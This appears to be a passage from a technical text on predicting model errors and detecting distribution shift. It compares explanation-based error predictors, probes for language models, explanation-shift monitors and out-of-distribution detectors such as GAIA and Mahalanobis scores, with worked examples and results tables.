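There are 78 sums, 26 each for the question, the passage and the answer. Each set of 26 has one sum for each of 25 word types, plus a total. For example, one sum covers the proper nouns in the question, and another covers the verbs in the passage.

In an invented example, the question is "When did the Harlow Bridge open?" The passage says that the bridge opened in 1932, and a distracting sentence says that the Milton Tunnel opened in 1958. If the model answers "1932" and relied on the bridge's name, the attributions might be 0.30 for "Harlow" and 0.20 for "Bridge", a total of 0.50 for proper nouns in the question. If it answers "1958" because it looked for any opening date, the total might be 0.04. The confidence score could be 0.90 in both cases.

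The last step is to train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. Ye and Durrett gave it 500 questions from the target data, each labelled with whether the model answered correctly. For a new question, the forest's score replaces the model's confidence score. They call this calibration, but they measured how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones, not whether it matches accuracy.

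### The coverage-F1 curve

To draw a coverage-F1 curve, one sorts the questions by score and lets the model answer only the top share c, called the coverage. The curve shows the average F1 score of these answers, F(c), as the coverage grows. A better ranking gives a larger area under the curve:

area = ∫₀¹ F(c) dc

The paper calls this area AUC, but it isn't the ROC AUC. Suppose a model answers four questions, two of them correctly, and its score ranks the correct answers first. Accuracy over the top one, two, three and four answers is then 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.50. These average 0.79, although the ROC AUC is 1. If the order is random, the expected area equals the model's overall F1 score, so areas are comparable only for the same model and questions.

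The table gives the areas on a scale of 0 to 100. The first and last rows are calculated from the model's overall F1 score. The calculation for the last row treats every answer as completely right or completely wrong, and partly correct answers would lower the value.

| Information used to rank the answers | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
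| Confidence score alone | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Top five probabilities, passage length, answer length | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| The same, plus counts of word types | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, plus SHAP attributions | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| The same, plus LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Perfect order | 94 | 92 | 94 |

The forest in the word-counts row had the same labels, probabilities and word types as the LIME forest and lacked only the attributions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the explanation. On SQuAD-Adv, adding the attributions raised the area from 77.4 to 83.9. The benefit is clearest for the quarter of questions with the highest scores, where the average F1 was 72.4 with the confidence score, 82.9 with word counts and 92.3 with LIME. The LIME figure is about as good as the model's performance on ordinary SQuAD questions.

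On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, LIME added only 1.1 and 1.6 points. These gains were consistent over 20 random splits of the data but would change few decisions. The share of answers that the forest correctly classified as right or wrong rose from 71.2% to 72.0% on TriviaQA and from 64.7% to 65.7% on HotpotQA.

The comparison somewhat favors explanations because neither forest had access to the text. A program with access to the question and passage might detect the mismatched names without attributions.

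### Why rescaling the confidence score can't do this

Developers could instead use the 500 labels to recalibrate the model's confidence score. Most recalibration methods apply an increasing function g to the score s, so for any two questions

s(x₁) > s(x₂) exactly when g(s(x₁)) > g(s(x₂))

The questions stay in the same order, so the model answers the same ones at every level of coverage. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that the order of the scores determines this kind of curve. Recalibrating the confidence score in this way would therefore leave the area under the curve on SQuAD-Adv at 70.9, however accurate the new probabilities were. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that the ROC AUC is also unchanged and points out that the Brier score can still improve because it depends on the actual probabilities.

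Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two possible answers, because it uses all the raw outputs, not just the top probability. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes two predictions with confidence scores of 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, their order reverses, with scores of 0.411 and 0.428. Raw outputs of 1, 0 and 0 for the first prediction and 3, 2.9 and 0 for the second would produce these figures. The higher temperature shifts more probability to the other answers in the first prediction, where both are moderately likely, than in the second, where one is likely and one is unlikely.

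Such reversals have little effect in practice. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, temperature scaling made image classifiers better calibrated but hardly improved their ranking. Averaging five networks improved the ranking most, because it added new information about each image.

No function of the confidence score can separate two answers that both have a score of 0.90, so new information is necessary. The forest can separate them if one answer relied on "Harlow" and the other didn't. In Perez-Lebel and colleagues' terms, attributions can reduce the grouping loss.

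### Why distracting sentences favour explanations

The confidence score was least informative on SQuAD-Adv, where it ranked answers only 2.9 points better than a random order, compared with 14.6 on TriviaQA and 9.4 on HotpotQA. That left more room for improvement on SQuAD-Adv. Word counts and lengths are also weak predictors of which answers are wrong there, because every passage contains a distracting sentence.

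On SQuAD-Adv, the attributions are directly related to the model's errors. Ye and Durrett explain that the distracting sentences typically contain the wrong names, so a model that gives weight to the names in the question is more likely to be right. The most important input to the forest on this dataset was the sum of the attributions for proper nouns in the question. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, it was the probability of the top answer. A model that fails to combine two facts may give weight to all the right words and still be wrong, and its attributions would not reveal the error.

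SQuAD-Adv thus resembles the case of the doctor and the watermark, but it is an artificial test. The distracting sentences all cause much the same kind of error, and the forest learned from 500 examples containing such sentences. A hospital's errors are likely to be more varied, as they were in the three-site X-ray test, where the location of the highlights predicted false alarms poorly.

### When the task changes too

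Ye and Durrett also tested a model trained for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They applied it to two related tasks, each with only two possible answers. In QNLI the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether the model's answers were right.

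| Information used | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score alone | 50.5% | 57.0% |
| Probabilities of all three original categories | 56.7% | 71.5% |
| The same, plus counts of word types | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| The same, plus LIME attributions | 75.0% | 73.6% |

LIME added 1.0 and 1.8 points. The large jump on QNLI came from the word counts, which include how many words the two sentences share. With two possible answers, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, so a forest can predict the model's errors by solving the task itself. It probably did so here, since the model's answers on QNLI were no more accurate than guessing.

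The confidence score did worse than chance on QNLI, with an ordinary AUC of 0.412, so the model's wrong answers tended to have higher scores than its correct ones. Reversing the ranking would have raised the AUC to 0.588, still far below the 0.820 that the forest reached with word counts.

### What else the labels could buy

For a hospital, 500 labels would mean 500 confirmed diagnoses. With these, it could estimate the model's accuracy to within about four percentage points and correct the model's average confidence. That might be enough if the hospital only had to choose between always following the model and always ignoring it. An error predictor is useful when the hospital has to decide case by case.

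Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the new examples, is a stronger baseline. Ye and Durrett fine-tuned the model on the same 500 questions and ranked its new answers by its confidence score.

| | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, original model | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| F1 score, fine-tuned model | 84.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| Area, original model with LIME forest | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
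| Area, fine-tuned model with confidence score | 92.7 | 77.6 | 82.5 |

Fine-tuning was slightly worse on TriviaQA but better on SQuAD-Adv, HotpotQA and both inference tasks, where it reached accuracies of 80.7% and 79.1%. On SQuAD-Adv, where explanations helped most, the same labels could teach the model to avoid the distracting sentences. But fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, which a hospital that buys a finished product may not have.

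The forest with LIME attributions needed fewer labels than the other methods. With only 100 labels, the area under the curve on SQuAD-Adv was 78.7 with LIME and 75.0 without it. With the same number of labels on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the forests without attributions did worse than the plain confidence score, while the LIME forest did slightly better.

The explanations also require a lot of computation, about two million runs of the model for 1,000 new questions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reduces this computation by training a second model to produce the attributions directly. An error predictor using these attributions was more accurate on new domains than one using a standard version of SHAP.

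A predictor that worked on new data without any target labels would be even more valuable. Forests trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA, or the reverse, beat the confidence score by 1.3 and 1.2 points respectively. But what the forest trained on SQuAD-Adv had learned about distracting sentences did not apply to the other two datasets, where it ranked answers worse than the confidence score did (72.9 against 76.7 on TriviaQA and 71.4 against 75.7 on HotpotQA).

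The results were better when the forest was also trained on ordinary SQuAD questions. Ye and Durrett used 1,000 of these and 1,000 from one shifted set, then tested the forest on an equal mix of SQuAD and a different shifted set. LIME raised the area in all six combinations, by 0.5 to 6.6 points over word counts. The largest gains were again on SQuAD-Adv, although the forests in those tests had not been trained on distracting sentences. They had probably learned what attributions look like when the model answers an ordinary SQuAD question correctly. A new hospital could do something similar with labelled images from the source hospital and one other site.

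### Error predictors for language models

Later researchers have tried to predict the errors of language models that write out their answers. Of these, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used the method closest to attributions. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, as it solved problems step by step. For each step they built an attribution graph, which traces how the input words and the features inside the network influenced the output. A classifier then used the shape of the graph and the strength of its features to predict whether the step was correct. The table gives the classifier's AUC on logic problems, arithmetic and school mathematics (GSM8K).

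| Test task | Best confidence measure | Graphs, trained on the same task | Graphs, trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.458 and 0.616 |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.551 and 0.696 |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.444 and 0.570 |

The graphs predicted errors better than every confidence measure on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks they did worse than the best measure in five of six tests, and clearly worse than guessing in two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors show up differently in different tasks. They also consider the method too computationally demanding for routine use. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on each, but none of those tasks was new to it.

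Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, had more success by looking only at the parts of a network that carry out the task. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found that a language model solves this task partly by comparing the price with each limit. Huang and colleagues located the internal values in Llama-3-8B that hold the results of these comparisons. To predict whether the model would answer a new question correctly, they copied these values from the new question into the model's processing of questions it already answered correctly. If those answers changed as they should, the model had probably made the new comparisons properly, so they predicted that its answer to the new question was right.

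They tested this on five tasks, each with two shifts, such as typing errors, another language or an unfamiliar currency. Their method predicted errors best in eight of the ten tests. With the unfamiliar currency, its AUC was 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the best confidence measure.

On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the confidence score did better than the researchers' method on ordinary questions (0.810 against 0.785) but worse when they added distracting text (0.770 against 0.810). As with SQuAD-Adv, looking inside the model helped when irrelevant text interfered. However, the shifts changed only details that don't affect the correct answer, and the method requires researchers to know in advance how the model solves the task, which nobody knows for a typical chest X-ray classifier.

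A simpler approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the average activations for TriviaQA questions that a model went on to answer correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. A new question scores higher the further its activations lie along the resulting direction. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUC was 0.880 on questions about which country a city is in, compared with 0.694 for the model's stated confidence. On GSM8K, the probe's AUC was 0.499, no better than guessing.

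Stated confidence is a weak baseline. For some of the smaller models it performed close to chance even on TriviaQA, and the study didn't test the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. A person also can't learn from a probe's score what the model relied on.

Error predictors can themselves rely on spurious features. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, note that if a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict its errors by recognising the subject of the question. Such a probe doesn't detect whether the model has learned a particular fact, and its predictions fail when the mix of subjects changes. They found that existing methods rely heavily on such clues, and that methods based on the model's own state, such as its confidence, remain more accurate under shift.

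Written reasoning is the easiest kind of explanation for people to read. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read a question and another model's full response and predict whether the answer was correct. They trained it on eight models' responses to MMLU questions, then tested it on TriviaQA. The baseline was the probability that a language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is right.

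| Method | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.839 | 0.155 |
| Predictor trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, recalibrated with 5% of the TriviaQA data | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Predictor trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |

The predictor ranked answers on the unseen set as well as a predictor trained on that set, but its scores were poorly calibrated. Recalibration with about 700 graded answers corrected most of the miscalibration and left the AUC unchanged, as expected from the ranking argument.

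It is less clear how much the written reasoning contributed. On MMLU, the predictor became less accurate when Xiao and colleagues removed the reasoning and left only the chosen option, but they didn't repeat this test on TriviaQA. The predictor may also be able to answer many of the questions itself, in which case its predictions reflect its own answers and not the quality of the explanations.

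## Detecting shift from explanations and from confidence

Most of the error predictors described so far learned from graded answers. A new hospital may have no confirmed diagnoses yet, but it can still check whether a model behaves differently there than it did on source data. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed doing this with attributions, for models that make predictions from tables such as patient records. Their detector has four steps:

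1. Set some source records aside before training the model.
2. Compute Shapley values for these records and for the new ones.
3. Train a second classifier to tell, from the Shapley values alone, which records are new.
4. Measure the second classifier's AUC on records it has not seen.

If the AUC is near 0.5, the second classifier does no better than chance, and the researchers conclude that the model treats the new records as it treated the old ones. A higher AUC indicates what they call an explanation shift. With 1,000 test records of each kind, chance alone could produce an AUC from about 0.475 to 0.525. The second classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up the Shapley values with fixed weights, so the weights show which features' attributions have changed.

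### Why a change in predictions always changes the attributions

A hospital could also just compare the predictions themselves. Mougan and colleagues prove that attributions contain at least as much information, using the fact that Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the base value:

Σⱼ φⱼ(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φⱼ(x) is the attribution of feature j. The proof takes two lines:

- If f(x) ≠ f(x′), the attributions for x and x′ have different sums, because the base value is the same for both.
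- Two lists of numbers with different sums can't be identical, so at least one attribution differs.

The converse is false. The paper's example uses the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the source data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The base value is therefore 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the attributions are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5. In the new data, the two features swap ranges.

| | A source record | A new record |
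|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.3 and 1.6 | 1.6 and 0.3 |
| Prediction | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Attributions | −0.2 and +0.1 | +1.1 and −1.2 |

The predictions have the same distribution before and after the swap, a triangle from 1 to 3 with its peak at 2. The attributions of x₁, however, lie between −0.5 and 0.5 before the swap and between 0.5 and 1.5 after it, so the second classifier could separate the two sets perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The preprint describes the distribution of predictions as uniform from 0 to 3, and the journal version, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025), as uniform from 1 to 3. Both are slips, but they don't affect the argument.

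Yet the model is exactly as accurate as before, because the true outcome in the new data is still the sum of the two features plus some noise. The detector can therefore give its strongest possible alarm even when accuracy has not dropped.

The alarm also depends on keeping the source data as the reference. If the hospital recomputed the base value on the new data, the attributions would be x₁ − 1.5 and x₂ − 0.5. Their distributions would match those at the source, so the alarm would disappear.

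### Errors that leave the attributions unchanged

A pure concept shift causes the opposite failure. Neither the predictions nor the attributions depend on the correct labels, so both stay the same when only those labels change. The report on the Lyon city council would get the same label and the same attributions at a newspaper in Montreal, where the label is wrong.

An early workshop version, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), presented the method as a way to detect and quantify a decline in performance, but the later versions state that it can't predict one. Explaining an actual decline takes much more information. The method in *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides a drop in performance among the shifts that caused it, but it needs labelled data from both the original and the shifted distribution and a known causal graph, a diagram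 of which variables influence which.

The detector can also miss a shift in the inputs. A feature that the model ignores has a Shapley value of zero, so the detector doesn't flag a change in that feature alone. This is usually an advantage. In one test, Mougan and colleagues added 1 to a feature that had nothing to do with the outcome. This clearly changed the inputs but not the predictions or attributions.

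But suppose model B from the two-model example, which uses only the hospital tag, is moved to a new hospital where tags are as common as at the source but are no longer associated with pneumonia. Its accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%, while its predictions and attributions would have the same distribution as before. Although a monitor that compared whole images might detect that tags now appear with different lungs, one based on attributions could not, because model B doesn't use the lungs.

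### Comparisons with simpler monitors

The main demonstration uses two features whose individual distributions stay the same while the correlation between them changes. The features were uncorrelated in the 50,000 source records and had a correlation of 0.2 in the 50,000 new ones. The model was a set of decision trees trained to predict the product of the two features. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, detected no difference in either input (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

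The attributions changed because the two features became correlated. For an exact product, each feature's Shapley value is half the product. The product averages 0 when the features are uncorrelated and 0.2 when their correlation is 0.2, so each average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. But the average prediction also rises, from 0 to 0.2, and in the journal version, monitors based on predictions detect this shift too. The tiny p-values therefore show that monitoring attributions has an advantage over checking the inputs one at a time, but not over checking the predictions.

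For some models, the shift is easier to detect from the predictions than from the attributions. If the model adds the two features instead of multiplying them, each attribution is the feature minus its average, and its distribution doesn't change. Only the relation between the two attributions changes, which a logistic regression can't detect, so its AUC would stay near 0.5. But the variance of the predictions would rise from 2 to 2.4, which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would easily detect in samples of this size. The proof shows that the attributions must differ in some way, but a particular detector may not find the difference.

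The journal version compares the monitors in two larger experiments. The first raises the correlation between two artificial features step by step. The second uses US income data and gradually adds people from a racial group missing from the training data. The table shows the correlation between each monitor's reading and the size of the shift. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one sample would have to move to match those in the other.

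| What the monitor compares | Artificial features | New group, logistic regression model | New group, decision tree model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a second classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a second classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, by Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Inputs, by Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

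Attributions were the only signal that did well in all three columns and clearly beat most others, but the Wasserstein distance between predictions came close behind, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. It also takes much less computation. These coefficients measure whether a signal rises steadily with the shift, not how small a shift the monitor can detect or how often it raises a false alarm.

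The stronger argument for attributions is that they can help a developer decide which features to investigate first. Mougan and colleagues trained models on census records of Californians from 2014 and applied them to people across the United States in 2018. For a model that predicted long commutes, the attributions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where the second classifier relied mainly on citizenship status. For a model that predicted employment, Puerto Rico again stood out, this time because of citizenship and military service, while the AUC for every other state was below 0.60. The researchers say it is still an open question whether the method would work for images or text.

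### Confidence and energy scores for single inputs

These monitors compare whole sets of records, whereas a doctor has to judge one X-ray. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the network's confidence, known as the maximum softmax probability. This method relies on the network being less confident on unfamiliar images. If confidence stays high, it fails for the same reason as the doctor's rule.

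The energy score uses all the raw outputs and skips the division in the softmax function:

energy score = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Suppose one X-ray has raw outputs of 3.2 and 1.0, and another has 0.2 and −2.0. Both pairs differ by 2.2, so both images get a confidence score of 0.90. But their energy scores are 3.3 and 0.3 (strictly, the energy is the negative of this score), so a detector might reject the second image as unfamiliar.

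The energy score therefore keeps information that the confidence score loses, but it isn't always useful. Adding the same amount to every raw output leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does little to constrain the overall level of the outputs. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares the two scores on networks trained on ImageNet. On a ResNet-18, energy had a slightly better AUC, here the chance that a familiar image scores above an OOD one (0.806 against 0.784 for confidence). On a ConvNeXt, energy did much worse (0.574 against 0.803).

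Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object in principle to using a network's uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A network can be uncertain about an ordinary input, such as a borderline case of pneumonia, and certain about a strange one. They also object to detectors that measure how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data, since a large distance doesn't necessarily mean the input is OOD. In their view, larger models and combinations of the two approaches don't solve the problem.

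### Abnormal gradients

*GAIA* (2023) uses the gradients behind heat maps to detect unfamiliar images. It builds on the observation that networks produce sensible heat maps for familiar images and messy ones for images from categories they have never learned. It looks for two abnormalities in the gradients of the raw outputs with respect to the network's feature maps, the same small maps that Grad-CAM combines.

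One sign of an OOD image is that it has far fewer gradients of exactly zero than a familiar image, which has many. A zero gradient means that a small change in that part of the map would not affect the output. GAIA computes the share of non-zero gradients in each map, squares the shares, adds them up and takes the square root. Two maps with shares of 0.1 and 0.2 give a result of 0.22. Shares of 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.92, which suggests an unfamiliar image.

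The other abnormality is that the average gradients of the maps, which Grad-CAM uses as weights, contain more extreme values for OOD images. GAIA computes these averages for all categories together, adjusts them by the gradients at the last layer, and combines them in the same way. Neither version needs source data, extra training or tuning.

The table gives the average AUC on three sets of familiar images, each mixed with several sets of OOD images. The percentages in brackets are the shares of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. GradNorm is an earlier method that measures gradients with respect to the network's weights. ASH modifies the network's internal activations before scoring the image.

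| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.895 (51%) | 0.743 (83%) | 0.793 (77%) |
| Energy score | 0.922 (40%) | 0.742 (83%) | 0.827 (71%) |
| GradNorm | 0.714 (64%) | 0.605 (86%) | 0.863 (55%) |
| ASH | 0.944 (26%) | 0.772 (81%) | 0.934 (32%) |
| GAIA, non-zero gradients | 0.993 (3%) | 0.949 (29%) | 0.869 (53%) |
| GAIA, average gradients | 0.975 (13%) | 0.864 (69%) | 0.919 (37%) |

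GAIA did extremely well on the small CIFAR images. On ImageNet it came third, behind ASH, which needed careful tuning, and narrowly behind RankFeat (0.922), which also looks for abnormal activations. GAIA works less well on transformers, because attribution methods designed for convolutional networks don't suit them. These tests are also easier to interpret than results from a hospital would be, because every OOD image belonged to a category the network wasn't trained on, so any prediction about it was wrong. An X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner still shows pneumonia or no pneumonia, and the network may well classify it correctly.

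### How gradient methods compare with newer detectors

Researchers continue to develop gradient-based detectors. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025), for example, uses the direction of the gradients. The gradients that would strengthen the predicted category point in mostly the same direction around a familiar image, but in conflicting directions around an OOD image.

Older gradient methods have done less well in later comparisons. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that GradNorm had an average AUC of 0.833 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, slightly below the 0.846 of maximum softmax probability. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) shows that performance depends heavily on the network. The detector it proposes uses the largest activations and the variance within each feature map.

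| Detector | EfficientNet | DenseNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.807 |
| Energy score | 0.756 | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| GradNorm | 0.548 | 0.863 | 0.888 |
| DAVIS, best version | 0.881 | 0.932 | 0.926 |

GradNorm was better than the confidence score on two networks and close to guessing on the third. A hospital that bought a finished classifier would have to know how each detector behaves on that network.

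Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested GAIA and 39 other detectors on a problem closer to the doctor's. They trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using photographs that had neither ink marks nor the colour charts that dermatologists place beside a lesion. The OOD photographs contained one or the other. The table includes the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, allowing for how much those representations normally vary in each direction.

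| Detector | Charts in colours like a lesion's | Charts in other colours | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.575 | 0.554 | 0.687 |
| GradNorm | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.724 |
| GAIA, average gradients | 0.506 | 0.477 | 0.656 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.636 |

GAIA was no better than guessing on the colour charts, probably because a photograph of a lesion beside a chart still shows the lesion, so the network still has evidence for its prediction. The comparison somewhat favours the Mahalanobis score, since Anthony and colleagues tried it on every layer of the network and reported the best layer for each kind of object, whereas GAIA had only one setting. Even so, the Mahalanobis score was worse than the plain confidence score at detecting ink. Missing the ink could do real harm, because the classifier was 20 percentage points less accurate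 on photographs with purple ink.

The paper's title refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Most of the detectors had a similar weakness: they were better at finding objects that resembled the features the classifier had learned to use. Anthony and colleagues confirmed this with chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and added a small square to the test images. The AUC of the Mahalanobis score was about 6 percentage points lower for dark squares than for bright ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, the detector became better at finding dark squares. A detector at the new hospital might therefore miss a mark because it looks nothing like the heart or lungs.

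Even the best detectors perform poorly when OOD images closely resemble familiar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on images taken from ImageNet's own validation set. Mahalanobis-type scores were best on six of eight networks, but when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, every combination of detector and network also accepted most of the OOD images.

### Whether a person could read these signals

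GAIA uses the components of an explanation but produces a single number. A doctor could use that number as a second confidence score and be more careful when it indicated an unfamiliar image. But it would not show the doctor a watermark or any other feature they could judge with their medical knowledge.

People can't reliably detect shift by looking at heat maps. In the GAIA paper's example of the heat maps that inspired the method, the map highlights the object in a photograph from ImageNet but nothing meaningful in one from an unknown category. However, in Adebayo and colleagues' tests, a network trained only on digits produced plausible heat maps of clothing.

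GAIA's experiments also suggest that most of the useful information lies outside the heat map a doctor would see. When the researchers used only the average gradients for the predicted category, as Grad-CAM does, the AUC on ImageNet was 0.781, slightly worse than the confidence score's 0.793. It rose to 0.919 when they used the gradients for all 1,000 categories and made the adjustment for the last layer.

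The explanation shift detector is easier to interpret because it identifies the features whose attributions have changed. A developer who learns that citizenship now affects a commuting model's predictions differently can ask whether citizenship should matter. But the detector's result applies to a whole population, so a doctor can't use it to decide which prediction to reject.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs may be the wrong aim for the doctor's original problem. Even an excellent OOD detector could accept an X-ray as familiar if its watermark was common in the source data. A faithful heat map could still show that the prediction depended on the watermark.
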